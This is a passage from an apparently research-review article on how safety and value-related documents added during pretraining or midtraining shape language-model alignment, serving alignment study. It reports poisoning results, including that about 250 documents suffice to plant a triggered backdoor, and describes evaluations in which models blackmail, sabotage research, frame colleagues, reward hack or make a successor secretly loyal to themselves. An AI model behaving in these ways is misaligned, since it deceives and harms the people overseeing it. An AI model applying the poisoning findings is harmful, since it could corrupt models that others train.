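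The order of the training data mattered a great deal. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the safety text and the differently filtered web text, using 500 million tokens of each but in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the copy trained on the safety text last, and by 35.9 points in the copy trained on it first. Both copies were trained on the same documents in the same proportions, so neither the share of the data nor the number of documents can explain the 15-point gap.

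The safety copy also refused more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, and it scored 0.9 points lower on average across four capability tests. The two copies differed at most weakly in how harmful a classifier rated their answers. The extra refusals didn't appear on Pythia. Questionnaires about values and personality showed no consistent difference between the OLMo copies, and which copy ranked as more sycophantic depended on the scoring method. Lu and colleagues conclude that the final window affected how well refusal lasts but did not shift the model's values more broadly.

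### The dose test

The relative dose is the size of a late intervention as a fraction of all the training before it. In the main experiment, it is 500 million divided by 49 billion, or 1.02%. Lu and colleagues varied it first by starting from later checkpoints and then by shrinking the window. Protection here means the refusal lost by the web copy minus the refusal lost by the safety copy.

| Pretraining before the window | Window | Relative dose | Protection |
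|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 500 million | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 500 million | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4.001 trillion | 500 million | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |
| 49 billion | 50 million | 0.102% | clear |
| 49 billion | 5 million | 0.010% | near zero |

The first figure is 9.1 rather than the 8.2 implied by the earlier averages because this test kept some prompts that overlap with the safety text.

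The 3.0 in the second row is very uncertain. Its standard deviation over three seeds is 4.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 14. That range includes both no protection and the full 9.1, so almost all the evidence for a decline across checkpoints comes from the first and last checkpoints.

Those two checkpoints differ in more than the dose. The number of safety documents stayed the same, but the later model had about 80 times as much pretraining. After DPO, its web copy still refused 85% of harmful requests on average, so it can't have lost more than 15 points. The web copy from the early checkpoint lost 32 points. The safety text therefore had much less damage to prevent in the later model, and a small protection figure would be likely at any dose. Lu and colleagues note that refusal was close to its ceiling on AdvBench and compare final refusal rates instead.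 The safety copy did no better than the web copy on those rates, and it did 4 points worse on XSTest.

The same bound counts against the resistance claim, which predicts that a behaviour taught late will wear off faster in a model with more pretraining. Here the later checkpoint had 80 times as much pretraining as the earlier one but lost less than half as much refusal. It was also far more capable, so this isn't a clean test.

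Shrinking the window avoids comparing different checkpoints, but it reduces both the share and the number of documents, so both hypotheses predict less protection.

Comparing the two kinds of test at the same dose is more informative. A window of 500 million tokens after 4 trillion and one of 5 million after 49 billion are both about 0.01% of the earlier training. The first contains a hundred times as much safety text as the second, and neither had much effect. This is the best evidence in the paper for the share hypothesis, but it depends on the later model having refused often enough beforehand for a drop to show.

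Another control suggests that protection isn't proportional to dose. The safety corpus has 219 million distinct tokens, so the full window repeated it 2.3 times. When Lu and colleagues used a single pass, less than half the dose, the copy lost 35.3 points on XSTest, compared with 35.7 for the full window and 51.2 for web text. On the other two benchmarks, the single pass gave slightly weaker protection than the full window.

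A better test would train the 4-trillion-token checkpoint with the original 1.02% share of safety text, which is about 41 billion tokens. If the protection returned, the share of the data would probably matter more than the number of documents. The experimenters would need much more safety text, since they would otherwise have to repeat the existing corpus almost 190 times. They would also need a harsher later stage, so that there was some loss of refusal to protect against.

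### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used backdoors to test whether the number of documents matters rather than their share of the data. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, including 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so their share fell about twentyfold without weakening the effect.

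Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which might have offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data. Again, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. If success required a fixed share of the data, the number of documents needed should have risen fourfold from the half to the double datasets. It rose at most two and a half times, because it stayed between 100 and 250.

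They also ran an experiment that closely matches the first part of Lu and colleagues' dose test. They took checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of pretraining and trained each one, at the same learning rate, on text that taught it to switch to German after a trigger. All three learned the behaviour within about four batches, which is 0.011% of the training before the first checkpoint and 0.003% of that before the last. The safety window, by contrast, had almost no effect at about 0.01%.

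The amount of earlier training made no visible difference here, but other settings did. In one set of fine-tuning runs, lowering the learning rate raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90. Packing many examples into one batch made each one less effective, perhaps because learning requires a certain number of successive updates. Increasing the harmless fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number needed.

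The near-constant number of documents needed to instil a behaviour is little evidence of whether the behaviour lasts. Further clean pretraining weakened the German backdoor slowly, while 2,000 examples that directly contradicted it nearly removed it. About 100,000 examples of clean fine-tuning nearly removed a different backdoor. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a triggered behaviour learned from 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus survived ordinary supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. It survived more strongly in larger models, and traces remained in the largest when the share was 0.0005%.

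### Rare triggers and broad preferences

A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere in the corpus outside the documents that introduce it, so no other text teaches the model what should follow it. A value differs because it has to guide the model in situations that ordinary text already covers.

Suppose 250 documents show a certain response to a situation. If the situation appears nowhere else, they are all the evidence the model has, however large the corpus. If 10,000 other documents show the opposite response in similar situations, the 250 are 2.4% of the evidence, and they fall to 0.12% if the rest of the corpus grows twentyfold. On this view, their share of the documents about similar situations matters, and when there are no other such documents, only their number does. For a value in an AI assistant, the relevant documents are mainly those that describe how AIs behave. These are a small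 part of the web, and many of them don't describe good behaviour.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied preferences between companies, which fall between a trigger and a value. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text plus a little text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They used no trigger, and measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Without the added text, the models did so 52% to 55% of the time, so they had little existing preference to overcome.

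Graf and colleagues report their results by share, but they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, which makes it possible to estimate the number of added tokens. The table pairs two models that saw similar amounts of the added text:

| Model | Share of tokens | Added tokens | Shift in base model | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | 0.26 million | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
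| 709M | 0.001% | 0.28 million | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

In each pair, the shares differ tenfold, yet the base models shifted by similar amounts. At an equal share of 0.001%, the smaller model shifted by 3.0 points and the larger by 11.1. The other model sizes follow roughly the same pattern, so the document count predicts the shift in the base model better than the share does. This count includes repeats, because each run reused the same 40 short texts. Model size also differs within each pair, which could explain part of the similarity in shifts.

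Supervised fine-tuning on unrelated chat and safety data removed most of the preference, at least in the larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept 40 to 60% of its shift in the runs shown, and the 709-million-parameter model kept about 15%. For the largest model, raising the share a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, increased the shift in the base model from 11.2 to 19.0 points, but after fine-tuning the shifts were 2.3 and 2.6. Larger models also kept less of this preference, whereas in the experiments of Hu and colleagues they kept more of the triggered behaviour. A backdoor that survives post-training is therefore weak evidence that a broad disposition would survive it.

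### Thresholds in data mixtures

A model can learn almost nothing from part of its training data until that part's share of the mixture passes a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies, then asked them for details such as a person's birthplace. A 410-million-parameter model answered almost no questions correctly when biographies made up 30% or less of the mixture, but answered about 80% correctly at 40%. A 70-million-parameter model started to improve only above 30%. Training longer at a lower share didn't help. At 20%, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still remembered almost none of them.

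Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of limited capacity. Let $r$ be the share of biographies, $p$ the frequency of one fact within them, and $M$ the model's capacity in bits. Using one more bit to store facts lowers the average loss by $rp$. Using it on web text lowers the loss by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because large models have already learned the most useful patterns. If the web loss falls with capacity as $A M^{-\alpha}$, the facts are worth storing only when

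$$rp > (1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

Below that point, a model that minimises its total loss stores none of them. The rule also implies that larger models can learn rarer facts. In the experiments, the threshold frequency fell roughly as $M^{-1.15}$, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

This could partly explain the near-constant count. In the main runs by Souly and colleagues, the number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size. If the required frequency falls as $M^{-1.15}$ while the corpus grows as $M$, the required number of documents changes only as $M^{-0.15}$, a drop of about a third between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A threshold on share could therefore look like a constant count in those runs. But under such a threshold, a model of fixed size would need twice as many documents when its corpus doubles, which doesn't fit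 the runs with half and double the data.

Lack of capacity probably would not stop a model from learning a value. The 70-million-parameter experiment used 320,000 biographies, so at the threshold each made up about one millionth of the training text. If 1% of a corpus consists of documents that all express the same value, that value appears about 10,000 times as often as one of those biographies. A long list of detailed rules, each mentioned in only a few documents, would be more like the biographies, and Gu and colleagues' remedy may help with such a list. Their 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies, but when they discarded half and showed the rest more often, its accuracy rose to 37%.

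Broad dispositions may have thresholds for other reasons. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the proportion of bad ones. Emergent misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code. The internal feature for the toxic persona was already more active at 5%, when the model still passed the tests for misalignment. The thresholds correspond to 1,500 and 4,500 bad examples, far more than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to teach GPT-3.5 to switch languages in response to a trigger. Since the total was fixed, the experiment can't show whether the share or the number of bad examples mattered.

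### The effect of the remaining data

A domain's share of the mixture determines both how much of its text the model sees and how strongly that text affects the updates. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training models on the same 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics, so the share and amount of mathematics never varied. Models scored 36.6% on a test of school mathematics when the mathematics came last, 0.8% when it came first, and 27.7% when it was mixed in throughout. Doubling the weight of the mathematics in the loss raised the mixed score to 38.6%. These results concern capabilities, but the order effect resembles the one that Lu and colleagues found for refusal.

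Diluting a set of examples with other data can even strengthen their effect, depending on what the other data is. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) returned to the archaic bird names that can make a model talk as if it were living in the nineteenth century. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an archaic name. When Michael asked about other subjects, the model adopted the old-fashioned persona in 8.1% of its answers. They then added 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with modern names, which cut the archaic examples' share of the data from 100% to about 3% without changing their number. The rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for everyone else.

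Clarke and colleagues suggest that the original data didn't show the model whether the old names went with birds or with Michael, and that the added examples settled the question. Some minimum number of archaic examples was still necessary. In a second model, 600 archaic examples produced the persona 77.3% of the time, but 100 in a training set of the same size produced it only 7.7% of the time. The experiments fine-tuned small models rather than pretraining them. In the poisonous-recipe experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment on fish-related prompts grew as the recipes' share of the data rose from 10% to 30%.

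This kind of contrast is a risk for a developer who wants a value to apply everywhere. The value-related documents may share something that other text about AI lacks, such as a format, a source or a fictional assistant's name. The model could then learn from the rest of the corpus to associate the value with that marker. Adding more ordinary text without the marker might strengthen the association, so the value would look well learned in tests that resemble the documents but be absent elsewhere.

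## Adding value-related documents late in base-model training

A developer who adds value-related documents only after pretraining can test several versions on one model without paying for a new pretraining run each time. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model that Tice and colleagues trained from start to finish took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost about $35,000, and frontier models cost far more. Their comparison of documents added throughout training with documents added near the end is the main experiment on whether a developer can add them late without losing much of their effect.

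### Documents about AIs that make good choices

Tice and colleagues started from 2,671 of their scenario questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written based on essays, podcasts and blog posts about AI risk. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For each question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar position takes the aligned action, with its reasons for rejecting the alternative. In a matching set, the AI takes the misaligned action. The documents look like news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters and film plots.

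Tice and colleagues trained one model with aligned documents throughout, as about 1% of its tokens (5 billion in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining). Two other models shared the baseline's ordinary pretraining. For one, they mixed 500 million tokens of aligned documents into the 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For the other, they added the same 500 million tokens after midtraining, in a continued-pretraining stage of 1 billion tokens, half of which were replayed midtraining data. They repeated all three designs with misaligned documents, then gave every model identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The percentages are the share of the 2,671 questions on which the model chose the misaligned option.

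| Documents added | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Aligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned, continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
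| Misaligned, continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, adding aligned documents throughout training cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On the held-back textbook questions, misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. Adding documents late in training changed the base models even more, with about a tenth as much synthetic text.

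Post-training narrowed the gap between the baseline and the three models trained on aligned documents. The baseline improved by about 10 points, while the other three got worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the focus on misuse in the post-training safety data. The lead over the baseline fell from 36 to 22 points with documents throughout training, from 44 to 20 with continued pretraining, and from 39 to 11 with midtraining alone.

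Midtraining and continued pretraining used the same documents, so the amount of text can't explain why continued pretraining ended 9 points ahead. In continued pretraining, the documents came last and made up half of the stage's tokens, compared with 1% in midtraining. Lu and colleagues found a similar order effect for refusal, but the relative dose in this experiment was only about 0.09%, roughly the level at which their safety text no longer gave clear protection.

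Every figure comes from a single training run. The standard errors are mostly 1 to 2 points and cover only differences in prompt wording, so the 2-point difference between continued pretraining and documents throughout could easily be due to chance. The results also depend on the system prompt. When it described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, the baseline chose the misaligned option 33.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for documents throughout, 13.8% for midtraining only and 9.4% for continued pretraining only.

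A model can also get a good score without these documents. The finished Olmo 3 7B, which had none of them in its training, chose the misaligned option on 15.2% of the same questions. It had about eleven times as much base-model training as these models and longer post-training, so it's unclear from this comparison which of the two helped. Adding the aligned documents also lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

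Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices less than adding aligned documents did. Tice and colleagues wrote a blocklist that flagged any document containing the name of an AI company, a fictional villain such as HAL 9000 or a common technical term. It also flagged documents that mentioned a robot or similar machine together with a negative word such as "manipulates". They designed the list to miss as little as possible, accepting many false alarms, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The filtered base model chose the misaligned option 30.9% of the time, 14 points less than the baseline. Most of that advantage disappeared after post-training, when the filtered model was at 30.8% and the baseline at 34.9%. A model with both filtering and aligned documents throughout finished at 15.6%, no better than one with the documents alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that a filtered model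 has seen hardly any examples, good or bad, of AIs in high-stakes situations, while the aligned documents describe both the temptation and the decision to resist it.

### Misaligned documents and further fine-tuning

The model with misaligned documents throughout its training finished 8 points better than the baseline. Post-training lowered its misaligned choices by 24 points, compared with 10 for the baseline. This model should have been among the hardest to improve if models reverted to pretrained behaviour in proportion to the amount of pretraining text behind it. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour is easier to train away from it.

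That can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of documents added late left models about 10 points worse than the baseline. The model had also begun to make misaligned choices less often before post-training, during the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, although misaligned documents were still about 1% of the data. Tice and colleagues checked their set-up and found no obvious mistake.

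They also tested benign fine-tuning by training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems, nearly a fifth as much text as they had used for supervised fine-tuning. The models generally stayed where post-training had left them. If they were elastic, the baseline should have drifted from 34.9% back towards 44.7%, and the model trained with misaligned documents throughout from 26.9% back towards 50.8%.

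This is some of the most direct evidence against elasticity, since the researchers knew each base model's score and checked whether the model returned to it. But the test was mild, because part of the new data nearly repeated earlier training data. The multiple-choice questions came from midtraining, and the models had already been trained on them again during supervised fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on harmful data had a very different effect. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions for extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained with aligned documents throughout, and no pretraining mixture did consistently better than the others. We would expect this if the documents made a well-behaved assistant more likely but left the base model able to produce other characters.

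### The same documents in a reasoning model

Tice and colleagues' models were too small for tests with tools or long conversations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports testing their documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of an already pretrained model on 230,000 aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on as many misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect.

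As expected, on Tice and colleagues' questions, the copy trained on aligned documents chose the aligned option most often and the copy trained on misaligned documents chose it least often. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies chose the aligned option far more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

The pattern didn't hold in ordinary chat. OpenAI used seven chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations likely to elicit deception. On five of them, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The copy trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the other did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both matched or beat the copy trained without the documents on every chat test. In tests where the model worked as an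 agent, such as impossible coding tasks that encourage cheating, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. Any extra training on synthetic text might have a similar effect, though. A fourth copy trained on documents about an unrelated subject would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. Scores on nearly all the chat tests improved during reinforcement learning, even though it included no safety training, and this improvement was larger than any effect of the documents.

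### Dose, placement and the kind of test

OpenAI's researchers tried only one amount of text, 340 million tokens, and note that it may have been too little. Tice and colleagues had used 500 million in their late variants, on models that had probably seen far less pretraining text. More tokens might have produced an effect strong enough to show up in the chat tests. But in the original experiment, misalignment rates had usually settled early in midtraining, which suggests that much of the text was unnecessary, at least for changing questionnaire answers.

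The documents' placement in training explains less. OpenAI added them after pretraining, much as Tice and colleagues did in their continued-pretraining variant, which scored within 2 points of the variant that had documents throughout. Earlier documents may still have effects that a questionnaire doesn't detect. Minder and colleagues tested inserting documents from the first token, using a wider set of measures.

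The type of test probably accounts for much of the apparent disagreement. Tice and colleagues measured choices between two written options, after a midtraining stage with a billion tokens of multiple-choice practice. Their documents also described the same situations as many of the questions. To check the questions, they gave them to GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when asked to answer as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. A model can therefore do well by recognising which answer an aligned AI ought to give.

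The original experiment's personality tests already suggested a narrow effect. Training on aligned documents barely changed the base models' scores on the five standard personality traits. It lowered their scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between models. OpenAI's failure to find a broad change in chat may therefore be consistent with the original experiment, which also showed no broad change.

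### Stories and reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) did find a large effect on agents. Its tests give a model a goal, some tools and an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's alignment training was chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in agentic scenarios the model therefore fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text, in which AIs in dramatic situations often behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this account. This fallback differs from elasticity because it happens in situations that post-training never covered and requires no further training.

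Researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which states how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behave as it describes. After a little general chat training, the model resorted to blackmail 19% of the time, compared with 65% for a model that wasn't trained on this material. The stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. About 12,000 of them, totalling roughly 30 million tokens, narrated a character's thoughts while it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

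OpenAI's results are partly consistent with this, because blackmail was one of the two chat tests on which its aligned and misaligned documents had different effects. The kind of document may still matter, since OpenAI's documents each describe a fictional AI making one decision, while Anthropic's describe the principles and character of the particular assistant that post-training then develops.

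Stories alone don't seem to be enough. Tice and colleagues tried 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, and 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character identified by a special token. Both did much worse on their test questions than documents written for the scenarios in those questions. Much of a long story is plot and scenery, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be unable to generalize from a fictional AI's kindness to a decision about its own shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues used far fewer tokens on larger models, and they don't know which features of their stories were necessary.

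They also turned their documents into questions and answers, to see whether chat could teach the same material. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately. Across their experimental models, those with better recall tended to blackmail less, so the models had probably learned more than how to recite it. The beliefs a model attributed to Claude still differed from those it gave as its own, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

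In post-training, too, the reasons in the data mattered more than the amount of data. When Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 30 million tokens of transcripts in which the model resisted temptations much like those in the tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the answers discussed the ethics of the choice, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such data. They got the same result from 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. As the last step in preparing that dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

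To test whether the documents' effects persist, Kutasov and colleagues compared a baseline with three models trained on constitutional documents, two of which had also trained on high-quality chat data. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that the models that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout. This is encouraging, but the tasks rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents promoted. The researchers don't expect the documents to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

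### Documents that explain later examples

Several motives can usually explain the same few examples of good behaviour. Model spec midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, first trains a model on documents that connect the behaviour with a particular value, in the hope that the model will generalise from the later examples according to that value. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the method as closely as the published material allowed.

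In one of the original experiments, some models trained on documents that linked liking cream cheese with affordability, and others on documents that linked it with America. Both groups then trained on the same examples of an assistant favouring cream cheese. If the method works, those examples should make the first group favour affordable products more and the second favour America more.

The documents might also do this on their own, without any help from the examples. Baines and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each model expressed the value, $T$, with and without the documents ($D$) and the examples ($E$), and calculated

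$$[T(D, E) - T(\text{no } D, E)] - [T(D, \text{no } E) - T(\text{no } D, \text{no } E)].$$

This subtracts the effect of the documents alone from their effect alongside the examples, so a positive result means the documents have more effect when combined with the examples. Of the twelve results (two values in each of six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama's result was 0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability, while Mistral Nemo's was 0.01 for America and 0.20 for affordability. The method can work, but which value it instills seems to depend a lot on the model.

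Adding value-related documents reduced agentic misbehaviour much more in one model than in another. Baines and colleagues re-evaluated the original study's trained versions of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 67% of scenarios after ordinary instruction training, 48% after about 10,000 examples of aligned reasoning, and 3% when the documents came before those examples. For Qwen3 the figures were 51%, 14% and 11%, so the documents made little difference.

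They then trained Qwen2.5 again with some of the aligned answers replaced by answers that broke the specification. With 2% of the answers replaced, or about 200 examples, misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31% in models trained on the documents, and from 44% to 65% in models trained without them. With 20% replaced, it reached 67% even with the documents, as high as after ordinary instruction training. Qwen3 returned to its starting level only when 80% of the answers were replaced. The documents therefore gave some protection against contrary training, but much more in Qwen3 than in Qwen2.5.

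### A clerk with two possible motives

Baines and colleagues ran a cleaner test at larger scale. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk either follows a charter of fairness rules, such as preferring the crew that has had fewer runs that year, or picks the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on documents about clerks who follow one of these policies, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. They then gave the model general instruction training, followed by training on 8,192 assignments in which both policies choose the same crew. The percentages show how often the model followed the charter in new cases where the policies disagree.

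| Midtraining | After ambiguous examples only | With 2% of examples favouring the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text, 190 million tokens | 37% | 5% |
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the model adopted the motive described in the documents. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples was enough to undo this, and five times as much midtraining raised the final figure by only 4 points. The same thing happened in Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters.

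The 2% figure understates the strength of the contrary data, because the ambiguous examples fit both motives equally well and all the others favoured the cheapest crew. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a rule that the larger dataset has the greater influence, since 164 late examples outweighed 190 million tokens of earlier training.

Documents favouring the cheapest crew were harder to override. A model trained on them chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after ambiguous examples. When 2% of the examples favoured the charter, it still did so 46% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained without the documents. This was the only clear case of resistance that Baines and colleagues found, and most of their conditions have a single training run. When they mixed 10% of examples for each motive with 80% ambiguous ones, most of the benefit of midtraining disappeared, whichever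 motive the documents favoured. If the model updates like a Bayesian, evidence for the two motives should cancel out. It may instead have learned to divide its choices between them.

Questions about the charter didn't reveal the change. The model with 164 contrary examples answered questions about the rules as accurately as the model without them and recited the rules as readily. Its answers about its own preferences favored rules over profit about as often. The two models differed only when assigning crews. Someone who evaluated them only by questionnaire would have concluded that the documents' effect had persisted.

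Reinforcement learning produced a similar split between knowledge and behaviour. Baines and colleagues added the charter training to a Gemma 4 model and rewarded the model for correct answers to ambiguous assignments. When it answered without reasoning, it followed the charter only 8 points more often than a control. When it reasoned, it often used the charter's rules to narrow the options, sometimes quoting them word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

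Developers hope that documents can also teach rules that nobody demonstrates in post-training. In another version of the experiment, the post-training examples all clearly favoured the charter but covered only five of its seven rules, while the documents covered all seven. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two undemonstrated rules 53% of the time, up from 19% without the documents. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of those rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

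They saw the same dependence in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma when they removed the worked examples of every rule from the documents. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model followed the charter 65% of the time with the usual documents and 37% with descriptions alone, compared with 22% for a control. Much of what the documents taught may have come from demonstrations written as prose. Kutasov and colleagues found that demonstrations were often insufficient without reasons, so documents probably need both.

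### Unrelated data and existing associations

The 164 contrary examples were evidence for another motive, but ordinary instruction data might also weaken an effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs with the same message. A separate language model then graded both copies' answers to 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and city planning.

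| Further general instruction examples | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

On this measure, the documents' lead over the answers fell from 36 points to 6 after fine-tuning on 2,500 unrelated examples and was no longer significant after 5,000, although Brazilek and Tidmarsh list survival under later fine-tuning among their contributions. The comparison between formats is also unfair, because the documents supplied 5.12 million tokens of relevant text and the answers only 0.19 million.

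Other results in the study are more favourable. Models trained on the animal documents also became more compassionate towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, and a significant difference remained after instruction training. Reinforcement learning for general helpfulness didn't reduce compassion for animals the way supervised fine-tuning did. However, the study used one small model and ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

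Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains why Tice and colleagues found much better persistence than they did. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs to a base model and did the assistant training afterwards. The amount of text also differs a hundredfold between the two studies, and the training methods differ too. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

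The outcome may also depend on what the model already associates with a behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. Learning to do this can cause emergent misalignment, perhaps because the model associates cheating with bad characters. Jose and Stastny tried to break that association in advance by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that portray reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating.

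The documents changed the model's stated beliefs. It described reward hacking more favourably, including in debates and under hostile prompts, and was more approving of its own cheating. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than a model trained without them. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them.

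Jose and Stastny argue that documents can create a new association but don't easily replace an old one. As evidence, they point to a model they trained on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, which adopted those views once it had learned to cheat. The documents about harmless hacking may even have strengthened the link they were meant to break, because they mentioned hacking and alignment together so often. The link could be broken more easily during reinforcement learning itself. When the system prompt said that hacking was acceptable in this case, the ordinary model still learned to cheat but ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to.

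## Adding values from the start of pretraining

Jose and Stastny argue that documents seen late in training rarely replace an old association. If they are right, a developer should do better by adding value-related text from the start of pretraining, before the model has learned anything that the text would have to replace.

### Why early text might last longer

Two models trained on the same data in different orders can end up different, which researchers call path dependence. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) tested this by varying the share of misaligned examples during pretraining. The share started low and rose for one model, fell from 80% to 5% for another, and stayed at 5% or 80% for two more. During pretraining, each model's behaviour roughly followed the current mix. After fine-tuning, the model that started with few misaligned examples was about as well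 aligned as the one with few throughout. The model that started with many was about as misaligned as the one with many throughout, so cleaner data later in pretraining didn't help it. These models made dozens of passes over their data, so the result may not apply to a language model that sees most documents once.

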